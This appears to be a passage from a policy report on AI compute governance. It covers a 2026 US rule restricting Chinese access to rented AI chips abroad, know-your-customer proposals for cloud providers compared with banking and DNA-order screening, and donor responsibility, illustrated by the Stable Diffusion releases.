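Operators that were already serving restricted customers at large scale have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will take this seriously. Operators that installed their chips while the 2009 opinion still protected rentals might reasonably feel that the government has changed the terms after the sale. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

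### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social-media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. The Bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. This exemption is the only part of the main rule that depends on what the customer does with the chips, and it could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because TikTok relies on recommendations.

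The exception is also the hardest part for an operator to check. Training a recommender system and training a chatbot both repeatedly update a model's weights. Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier to detect training, not to identify the kind of model being trained. An operator could ask the customer to declare its purpose, and might notice network traffic that is unusual for a recommender. Otherwise, it would have to read the customer's code or take the customer's word.

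### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

Total processing performance, or TPP, multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H100s at the limit = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

TPP includes bit length so that chips can be compared. An H100 can perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but each counts for half as much, so its TPP stays the same. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 333 B200s. Nscale's cluster is nearly seven times that size.

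A cluster of 760 H100s is very small by the standards of the largest training runs. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 381 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would take more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶, which is longer than any developer competing at the frontier would wait.

The Bureau could have set the limit ten times higher and still stopped Chinese companies from training the most advanced models abroad. But it said it wants to restrict computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and 760 chips are much more useful for running a model than for building one from scratch. They are also enough for a good deal of fine-tuning and research. A low limit also makes evasion harder, because a developer would have to combine many small rentals to get a useful amount of computing power.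 Whatever the Bureau's reasons were, the limit restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power in general, not only for frontier training.

TPP also measures how fast a group of chips can work rather than the total number of operations they perform. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds the limit, although at 40% utilisation it could perform only about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. If it rented 750 H100s for a year, it would stay under the limit but could perform 9.5 × 10²⁴, about 27 times as many. A rule aimed at the size of training runs would count total operations, as the European and Californian laws do. Counting chips has a practical advantage, because when an operator signs the contract it already knows whether the rental exceeds the limit.

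The obvious way around the limit is to rent 700 chips in each of several places, so the rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", sites whose networks let their machines work as one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the sites count as linked, and to consider keeping the machines that serve restricted customers separate from the rest. A developer that splits its rentals among unrelated companies would be harder to catch.

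### Five countries with an extra licence requirement

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may end up somewhere the United States has not allowed. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other senior officials. The Bureau also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

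Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. So an American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without the extra licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs a supplier that has one. The American company still needs a licence under § 744.24 to serve large Chinese customers there.

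The two licence requirements address different problems. The country licence gives the Bureau a chance to review a buyer before the chips are shipped. The rental rule in § 744.24 covers chips that stay at their declared location, so it can't do anything about chips smuggled from Singapore to China.

### Objections to the rule

One complaint about the rule concerns who wrote it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The worry is that people without the Bureau's licensing experience may have made mistakes that its own staff would have caught,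 though the rule has the same force whoever drafted it.

The government also skipped the usual step of inviting comments before a rule takes effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that agencies often reserve skipping this step for emergencies, and that the Commerce Department relied on powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The government had a fair reason to act quickly, because a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and move their work, as some were already hurrying to do in November. But a mistake in the definition of a linked data center now affects operators for months before anyone corrects it.

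The choice of countries is harder to defend on the published evidence. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule does not explain, country by country, why these five present a higher risk. Part of the explanation may be Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Indonesian officials who raided its subsidiary found unused server racks with no chips in them.

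Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Megaspeed's links with Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. The rule doesn't cite the case as its reason. The allegations help explain the attention to Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia much more than the attention to Brazil.

None of the governments that Ang quotes rejected the rule outright. Singapore described itself as a "trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies that use their association with the country to break other countries' laws. A Thai vice-minister said Thailand did not want American goods to pass through it to China, and promised closer scrutiny of data centers. Indonesia was asking its industry about the likely effect on investment. Malaysia had said a few days before the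 announcement that it was checking whether imported chips had since left the country. These replies suggest that the threat of a licence requirement may have encouraged some cooperation, though Malaysia and Indonesia had started their inquiries earlier.

Enforcement is a more serious weakness. The Bureau has to review applications for data centers all over the world, trace chips in five more countries and investigate companies that didn't apply. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes bipartisan opposition to proposed cuts to the Bureau's budget. Any smugglers who ignored the old licence requirement may also ignore the new one. As Bureaucracy Times argues, the government hasn't shown how much of the problem new licences will solve and how much it could have solved by enforcing existing rules.

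However, rental is easier to police than smuggling, because both sides usually want to keep doing business openly and the operator needs to keep its chip supplier. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. Moonshot AI's decision to drop its $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia suggests that the rule can change behaviour before any inspection.

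Operators don't yet know how much compliance will cost. Finding a customer's ultimate parent may take a few minutes for a listed company and weeks for one owned through a chain of private funds. At the $2 an hour per H100 assumed earlier, a customer that kept 760 H100s for a year would pay about $13 million, so an operator will have few customers of that size and can afford to investigate them properly. The burden is heavier for an operator with many smaller customers, because it may have to add up the computing power that several Chinese companies use at the same site. Ang quotes the response of the data-center company Digital Realty's regional head to the announcement, which was that it was "still an interim rule".

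The Chinese government objects to the rule as a whole. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson accuses the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that it applies US law to other people's business abroad. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the warning came days before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, so it may have been partly a negotiating position.

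The description is accurate but incomplete. The chips are the main connection between Nscale's Norwegian rental and the United States. The American answer is that US export law has long applied to American technology after the first sale, and that a company that doesn't accept those conditions can buy other chips. That answer was stronger for companies that bought their chips after November 2026 than for those that bought earlier and had planned to rent them to Chinese customers.

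### Data centers inside the United States

The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers to "overseas data centers". If an American company buys chips at home, keeps them in Virginia and rents them to a developer in Shanghai, it doesn't appear to need a licence under § 744.24, because the chips never leave the country. The older rules on weapons and military intelligence could still apply, and a 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Wiley concludes that the Bureau has narrowed its 2009 position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned it.

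This may be partly deliberate. American investigators can demand records from a company in Virginia and shut off its machines much more easily than they can in Johor. But it doesn't fit well with the Bureau's reasons for the rule, because a model trained on rented chips could help China's army just as much wherever the chips are. The limits of the Bureau's powers may be a better explanation. The Bureau controls exports, and it would probably need legislation like the Remote Access Security Act to treat the rental itself as an export.

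### The model makes no difference

Whether an operator needs a licence depends on where its customer is based, not directly on the risk from the model. The start-up in the hospital example rented 2,000 H100s, or about 31,600,000 TPP, which is more than twice the limit. An American start-up could rent that many chips in Norway without triggering § 744.24, even if it planned to publish a model that could write malware. If a Chinese university wanted the same chips to study protein structure, the operator would need a licence. It would need one even if it lent the chips for free, since the rule covers "access" and doesn't mention payment.

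Officials can consider a project's purpose when they review an application, so the protein researchers might still get their chips. The malware start-up never has to apply, so nobody reviews its project.

The Bureau has a reasonable argument for looking at the customer. The May 2025 guidance depended on the model's purpose, which an operator can rarely see and a customer can easily misstate. A general-purpose model can also go from office use to military use without any change to its weights. An operator can often check where a company has its headquarters, however, and a government that distrusts China's army has grounds to worry about any powerful model that a Chinese company controls. But the test depends on good evidence of ownership. A developer that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and no longer had a Chinese parent company might fall outside the rule while keeping the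 same staff and plans.

The rule also doesn't distinguish between closed and open-weight models. American export regulations generally don't cover information that its owner has published, which is why the Diffusion Rule didn't control open weights. A Chinese laboratory that can't rent 800 H100s can still download an American open-weight model and fine-tune it in China. The restriction on compute would make it harder for the laboratory to train its own model from scratch, but wouldn't stop it from getting a good one.

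A breach of the rule could still matter to someone harmed by a model. Suppose the start-up in the hospital example had a Chinese parent company, and the cloud company served it from Norway without a licence. The hospital's lawyers would present the missing licence as evidence of carelessness. American courts usually accept a breach of the law as evidence only if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the Bureau does list "targeted cyber-disruption" among the dangers it has in mind. The lawyers would also have to show that the Bureau would have refused a licence, because if it had granted one, the model would have done the same damage.

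## What would a know-your-customer rule require, and how well do such rules work?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require a compute provider to identify its customers, keep records and report certain customers to the government. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. Their records help investigators, but the authorities recover very little criminal money, and some lawful customers lose their accounts. Compute may be an easier case because so few customers train very large models, but a rule that covered every small account would lose that advantage.

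### How banks do it

When a company opens an account at an American bank, the bank collects its name, address and tax number and checks them against documents or databases. It then identifies the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it and someone who controls it. The bank also rates the customer's risk. A bakery with one local owner needs little attention, while a currency exchange with offshore shareholders will have to explain where its money comes from.

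Once the account is open, software compares the customer's transactions with what the bank expects. If the bank can't explain an odd pattern, it sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury, normally within 30 days. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. It generally keeps its records for five years.

A bank that neglects these steps is liable for that failure, but it isn't guilty of drug trafficking if a customer turns out to be a trafficker. American courts have also generally refused to let crime victims sue a bank just because it broke the reporting rules. A bank that knowingly moves criminal money, however, commits a crime itself.

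The reporting rules for banks had little effect until the government enforced them. According to Egan and Heim, regulators ignored breaches from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply across the industry, as did evasion by customers.

### Egan and Heim's plan for compute

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal adapts this approach to developers of the largest AI models. The checks would apply only above a threshold of total computation. They suggested a threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time, which only a handful of models would have reached. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry.

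Above the threshold, a provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and each beneficial owner's birth date, nationality, home address and identity number. It would check these against government registries and get a general description of the customer's intended use of the compute. During the contract, it would watch for changes in use, such as when a customer that said it was running a finished model seemed to be training a new one.

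The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report customers who matched one. Warning signs could include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, having unexplained funding, or ordering much more compute than today's leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, inspect providers and fine those that deliberately ignored it. The unit could also tell a provider to stop serving a customer.

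Some of the suggested warning signs are very broad. One is having a director or senior manager who is currently affiliated with a research institution in a "country of concern", which would include many ordinary scientists with a visiting post in China. If a provider risks a fine for missing a dangerous customer but nothing for turning away a harmless one, it may avoid companies that employ such people.

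### American attempts since 2021

The US government first sought a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies because of hackers, who rent American servers under false names, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* reported that the department had 180 days to do this. The department took three years to publish a proposal.

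By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had told the department to propose a second duty, to report foreigners who used American clouds to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Until officials wrote a more precise definition, that meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a very large cluster.

The department's January 2024 proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), combined the two orders. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect a name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used for access. It would also have had to identify any beneficial owners and form a "reasonable belief" about the identity of each customer and owner, the same standard banks use. The provider could have chosen its own methods but would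 have had to describe them to the department every year.

A provider that knew a deal with a foreign customer could lead to training a large model of this kind would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the model's weights. Free trials and investments paid in cloud credits would also have counted as deals. Violations would have carried much the same penalties as breaches of the export rules.

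The rule's reporting duty would have affected very few deals, but its identity checks would have covered every foreign account, even one that rented a single small server. Neither would have covered a model trained by an American company with American owners. A start-up like the one in the hospital example would have had to show only that it was American.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, would have applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster, whether their customers were American or foreign. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September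 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. SB 53, which replaced it a year later, places no such duties on operators.

| | American banks | Egan and Heim | Commerce Department, 2024 | California's SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to check | All customers | Customers above a compute threshold | Foreign customers of any size | Customers using enough compute to train a covered model |
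| Find the real owners? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What to report | Suspicious activity, normally within 30 days | Customers who match a high-risk profile | Large training runs by foreigners, within 15 days | Nothing unless the attorney general asks |
| How long to keep records | Generally five years | No period given | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years |

Under SB 1047, a customer could have trained a covered model on a cluster too small to trigger the operator's duty to identify its customers. The duty applied only to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s if the bill counted operations on 16-bit numbers. The bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

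### What became of the cloud rule

Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the AI reports. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could still have finished that part, but it doesn't appear to have. AGORA lists the whole rule as a proposal that has not been enacted.

Members of Congress have since tried to revive the idea. A draft bill prepared for Representative Josh Gottheimer and dated 11 January (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies if a customer had links to certain foreign entities. The next day the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That bill concerns export licences, but a provider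 can't tell whether it needs a licence without knowing who its customer is.

In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse, which they generally can't do now because American law bars them from giving customers' records to the government. But in the same announcement, Moolenaar says the bill will "require" companies to verify their users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also describes the bill as a set of know-your-customer rules.

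The legal barrier that Gottheimer wants to remove would matter under any know-your-customer scheme. American law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports. A cloud company that gave the government a customer's records on mere suspicion would have no such general protection, so it has a good reason not to report.

Export controls have brought know-your-customer duties into American law, through the January 2026 conditions for selling H200 chips to China and the ownership checks in the November 2026 rule. Both concern access by China and other restricted countries, and neither gives officials a general picture of who is training the largest models.

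### Do the banking rules catch criminals?

Measured by the money recovered, know-your-customer (KYC) rules have had little success in finance, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls KYC for compute a natural extension of its "success in finance". In a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, the policy researcher Ronald Pol compared the roughly $3 billion that authorities confiscate from criminals each year with the roughly $3 trillion that criminals make, a recovery rate of 0.1%. He put the cost of compliance at roughly $300 billion, a hundred times what governments recovered. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that authorities in member states froze or seized about 2.2% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014 and finally kept about 1.1%.

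These percentages are rough, because nobody can measure the profits of crime directly. They also leave out crimes that never happened because the criminal couldn't find a bank, and confiscation depends on police and courts as much as on banks. But even if Pol's estimate were ten times too low, criminals would still keep 99% of the money.

Banks do a lot of work for each useful report, according to a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. The 19 banks surveyed had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. If that rate held across all 19, there was about one follow-up for every 600 alerts. The institute wants lighter rules, and its measure misses reports that investigators find later in FinCEN's database. The US Government Accountability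 Office surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies and found in 2020 that about 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. So the reports seem much more useful for investigations already under way than for starting new ones.

Large banks still fail at basic monitoring. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors found that for six years it had not automatically monitored 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. The bank had neglected its monitoring to save money. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. The case shows that regulators will punish a bank severely, but that an inadequate system can run for years before they do.

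Lawful customers also suffer when banks become cautious. In a 2017 survey of 305 American charities that work abroad, commissioned by the Charity & Security Network, about two thirds reported problems with their banks, such as delayed transfers, unusual requests for documents and closed accounts. An aid group that sends cash to Somalia looks risky and earns a bank little, so closing its account is the easy choice. A university laboratory with foreign members and a small budget might look much the same to a cloud company.

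### How much of this applies to compute?

Compute is in some ways easier to monitor than money. A large training run takes weeks, rather than the seconds a payment takes, so the government could receive a report while the provider can still cut off the customer. Criminals can also avoid banks by using cash or cryptocurrency, but training a large model always requires a great many chips.

Checks on large compute orders should also cost much less in proportion than compliance costs banks. A customer that rents 8,000 H100s for 30 days pays about $11.5 million at $2 an hour, so a $10,000 background check would add less than 0.1%. The Government Accountability Office's 2020 study of 11 banks found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest and less than 1% at the largest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the cloud proposal, calling KYC requirements "costly,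 burdensome (especially to small businesses)" and ineffective against large-scale abuse. This is a good objection to checking every foreign account, but it is much weaker against a rule that applies only to orders worth millions.

Reports from compute providers would also be much harder to act on than reports from banks. Banks report signs of crimes such as fraud or tax evasion, which the police know how to handle. Training a large model is legal almost everywhere. A compute provider can usually tell the government only who is training a model and how big it is, and officials may have no law under which to act. Egan and Heim acknowledge that there are no established agencies or resources for policing cloud access like those for money laundering. Until there are, most reports would go to people with little idea what to look for.

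### A closer comparison: DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA face a problem more like a compute provider's. They sell a general-purpose product to researchers, very few of their customers are dangerous, and one mistake could be catastrophic. In 2009, several large manufacturers formed a consortium whose members voluntarily screen orders. They compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. If a sequence matches, a specialist reviews the order before it ships.

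Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system with the FBI's approval. They ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The experiment, which they described in 2024, shows that checks which work on honest customers can fail against someone who has studied them. It doesn't show that the suppliers would have filled an undisguised order.

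Splitting is a problem here too, because a customer can order short pieces and join them. In 2023 the US health department therefore advised manufacturers to reduce the shortest sequence they screen from 200 letters to 50 by October 2026. DNA companies can do this because they have to read a sequence to make it, whereas a compute provider has promised not to read its customers' code or data. Compute providers would have to screen entirely by the customer's identity, the size of the order and the stated purpose, which is the weaker part of the screening DNA companies do.

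### Shell companies, resellers and split orders

The simplest way for a dishonest customer to hide is behind a company that exists only on paper. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards already required such firms to identify their clients, but nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identification at all.

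The 25% rule for owners also leaves gaps. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them counts as a beneficial owner by shareholding, and the provider has to work out who controls it. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of company owners would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the register, which now covers only some foreign companies.

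Their better answer is that so few customers buy compute on this scale that a government team could investigate each one. A company that spends $11.5 million on chips in a month usually has staff, investors and a history, and a provider can refuse a customer that has none of these. Journalists found out who owned Spring without any special powers.

Resellers add a layer between the provider and the user. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would make American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. A provider would have to ensure that each reseller had its own identification programme, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem. This is sensible, because the provider is the only party in the chain that the American government can easily fine. But the provider would have to supervise resellers in countries where it may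 have no staff.

Customers can also split an order between providers. Bank customers split cash transactions to avoid the reports that banks must file on those above $10,000, and Congress eventually made this a crime. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computation to the Commerce Department or an accredited auditor twice a year, and share information with each other to detect split orders. Reporting twice a year is too slow to stop a training run that lasts a month, but it could expose a customer that repeatedly splits orders.

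American competition law may restrict rival compute providers from sharing information about their customers. US officials said in 2014 that companies could normally share information about cyber threats, and Egan and Heim suggest similar guidance for compute. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This works only if a customer gives both companies the same name, so it depends on the identity checks.

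### Privacy and trade secrets

*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade group i2Coalition, asked the Commerce Department to let providers rely on what customers certify about their models. Otherwise, providers might feel they had to inspect customers' work to protect themselves. A false certificate is easy to sign, so this approach would do little to stop customers who lie. But a false certificate gives the provider a clear reason to end the contract and can give prosecutors evidence of intent.

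*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) mentions the criticism that KYC for cloud companies conflicts with privacy law, and doubts that monitoring customers' use of AI on the necessary scale is legally or commercially practical. That doubt is well founded for a scheme that monitors how millions of people use finished models, but Egan and Heim's scheme relies on company records and bills, most of which a large customer has already given to its bank.

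Trade secrets are a harder problem than privacy. A developer that describes its purpose to Amazon, Google or Microsoft is giving that information to a competitor. The report proposed in 2024 would also have recorded when the next model should be ready and roughly how large it would be, which rivals and investors would want to know. A rule could reduce this risk by having the developer send its purpose directly to the government, while the provider reported only the customer's identity and the size of the order. However, the provider would then have less information to compare with the customer's actual use.

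### Foreign clouds and ageing thresholds

Customers who dislike the checks may switch to cloud providers in other countries. Companies that commented on an earlier outline of the rule feared that the power to bar certain foreigners from American clouds would send business to foreign ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which introduces the proposed rule.

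A customer that needs 10,000 chips would find it difficult to move to a foreign cloud provider, though one that needs eight could do so easily. Most of the world's large data centers belonged to American companies when Egan and Heim wrote, and foreign operators depend on American chip designs. Washington could therefore make foreign providers adopt similar checks by threatening to withhold chips. The November 2026 export rule already uses this leverage for Chinese customers. Egan and Heim would prefer agreement with allies, because repeated threats would give other countries a reason to buy non-American chips.

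A fixed threshold also goes out of date. The US government set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in the early 1970s and never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to more than $70,000. American banks now file about 20 million of these reports a year, most of them about ordinary business.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two reasons. Egan and Heim expected the compute used in training to double every six to twelve months, so a limit that covered a handful of models in 2023 would soon cover many more. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below a limit set at the original figure. A regulator would therefore have to choose between raising the limit to keep it at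 the frontier and lowering it to keep covering models at a given level of danger. Lowering it would bring more customers under the rule and increase costs every year.

### One customer from sign-up to report

Suppose a law combines Egan and Heim's checks with the 15-day report from the 2024 proposal and sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in Dubai asks to rent 8,000 H100s from an American provider for 30 days to train what it describes as a weather model.

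The provider can calculate from the order that, at 40% utilisation, the run would reach about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 83% of the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80%, which this customer would pass on the 19th and 29th days. A careful provider would start its checks before the first day, since it can already estimate the total.

The company supplies its registration papers, a list of directors and its bank details. The founder owns 60%, and a trust in another country owns the other 40%. The provider asks who benefits from the trust. The founder sends a name and a passport, and the provider doesn't find the person on any sanctions list. But it can't find out where the trust's money came from, so it rates the customer high-risk and keeps asking.

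On the 28th day, the company asks for 15 more days. That would bring the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, crossing the threshold on the 37th day. The provider tells the company that it will cut off access before then unless the company explains its funding. The company produces a letter from a lawyer saying that the trust's money came from selling a shipping business. The provider confirms the sale, accepts the explanation and extends the contract. Within 15 days it sends the government a report naming the company and its owners and giving the size and dates of the run.

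The provider still doesn't know whether this is a weather model. Its power and network readings show that the customer is training something large, which fits the customer's description but would also fit a language model. An official who reads the report can ask for more information, visit the company or do nothing. To stop the run, the official would need grounds under some other law, because the KYC rule only required the provider to identify the customer.

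Now suppose the model was a language model after all, the company publishes its weights, and a criminal uses it to attack the hospital. The provider has broken no KYC rule. The police can use the provider's file on the customer to identify the people behind the model, whom they might not have found otherwise. The hospital's lawyers could also use the file to show that the provider rated the customer high-risk and kept serving it. American banking law keeps suspicious activity reports out of civil lawsuits, but not the ordinary account records behind them. Without similar protection, a compute provider would have a reason to rate every customer low-risk.

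## Does a provider that gives compute away bear more responsibility than one that sells it?

A provider that gives compute away should usually bear more responsibility than a rental cloud for dangers it knows about, and less for dangers it failed to discover. It reads proposals, chooses projects and often wants the results published, so it may learn of a danger that a seller would never hear about. But it earns little from the project and may have few people to review it. In the best-known cases, the researchers decided what to release, and the one donor that tried to stop a release failed.

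### What changes when compute is free

The common law has traditionally made a similar distinction between lending something for free and hiring it out. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder for free has to warn the neighbour of any defect the lender knows about. A company that hires out ladders also has to take reasonable care to inspect them, because it can spread the cost over its customers.

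There are good reasons to expect more of a donor. A company that rents compute to any paying customer can say it treated everyone alike, but a donor chose which project to support and turned others away. A donor also loses no revenue by refusing. And it can't easily argue that the developer would have found compute elsewhere, since people who apply for free compute often can't afford to rent it.

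Donors also often want an open release, but a science agency that hopes a model will be free to download doesn't hope that criminals will use it, and wanting open publication doesn't induce anyone to train on pirated books. The wish would matter more in a negligence case, because a donor that asked for publication could hardly claim it was unexpected, whereas a cloud provider that only rents out compute may not know that its customer plans to publish the weights.

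However, donors can respond to liability by giving less. They can also stop reading proposals closely, or replace grants with a discount for anyone who signs up, and would then know as little about the projects as a seller does. People with no other way to train a model would lose the most.

Calling donated compute "free" can be misleading, because many donors get something in return, such as publicity, technical feedback or a model they can sell access to.

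### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a start-up that was itself a cloud customer, donated compute for training the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion. It gave two researchers from CompVis, a university group in Munich, access to a cluster of machines it used from AWS. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the London judgment discussed earlier, reconstructs these events from emails and chat messages. Researchers at CompVis and Runway, another start-up, led the work and trained the model on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. Stability also gave computing services to LAION, the German nonprofit that had compiled the list.

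In August 2022, CompVis published versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion on its own web pages, under a licence that banned certain harmful uses. It thanked Stability for "a generous compute donation". Stability announced the release and offered version 1.4 through its commercial service, DreamStudio, which had more than 1.5 million users by October. Stability's chief executive had called the model "our cutting edge open image model" while raising money.

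Getty argued that all this made Stability responsible for the release, but the judge disagreed. She found that Stability had funded, helped with and publicised the model, while CompVis had published it. Giving the researchers compute and money did not make Stability directly liable for any infringement, and even commissioning the work would not have done so.

The ruling protects donors less than it seems to. Getty had expressly given up any claim that Stability was jointly liable with the researchers, so the judge didn't have to decide whether they had pursued a common design. Stability also accepted that it was responsible for later versions, which it published itself. Getty was due to argue its appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal is about whether a model can be an infringing copy, not who released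 this model.

Two weeks before the public release, an engineer at Hugging Face, the company that would host the weights, warned Stability's staff in a chat about the model's name. If someone used the open academic model without safeguards to "generate horrible things", he wrote, that use might be hard to separate from Stability's filtered service, because both had the same name. He suggested renaming the academic model. The name stayed the same, and Stability got publicity from a release it didn't control. A donor that accepts publicity on those terms can fairly expect some of the criticism as well.

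The emails also show that a company selling compute can know a lot about a customer's model. In June 2022, Stability's chief executive emailed Amazon about preparing for the launch and included a link to the model's code. Amazon was being paid for compute and Stability was giving it away, but both knew of the model about two months before the public could download it.

### The donor that objected

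In October 2022, Runway published Stable Diffusion version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee asked both companies to explain themselves in a public thread, *Report: Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied that nobody had breached any rights and thanked Stability "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability then withdrew its request.

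Stability may have had a good reason to object. Its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, wrote that week that the company had been holding back because regulators and the public were worried about illegal and harmful uses. But it doesn't seem to have agreed with Runway in advance on who would approve a release, and a clause on this in the grant agreement would have been more useful to Stability than a takedown request. Stability's intellectual-property claim also looked weak, because version 1.5 continued the training of version 1.2, whose licence let anyone distribute modified copies.

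In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the training data behind version 1.5 included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Stability paid for the computing power used to produce the dataset and train the model. A Stability spokesperson emphasised that the company had not released that version.

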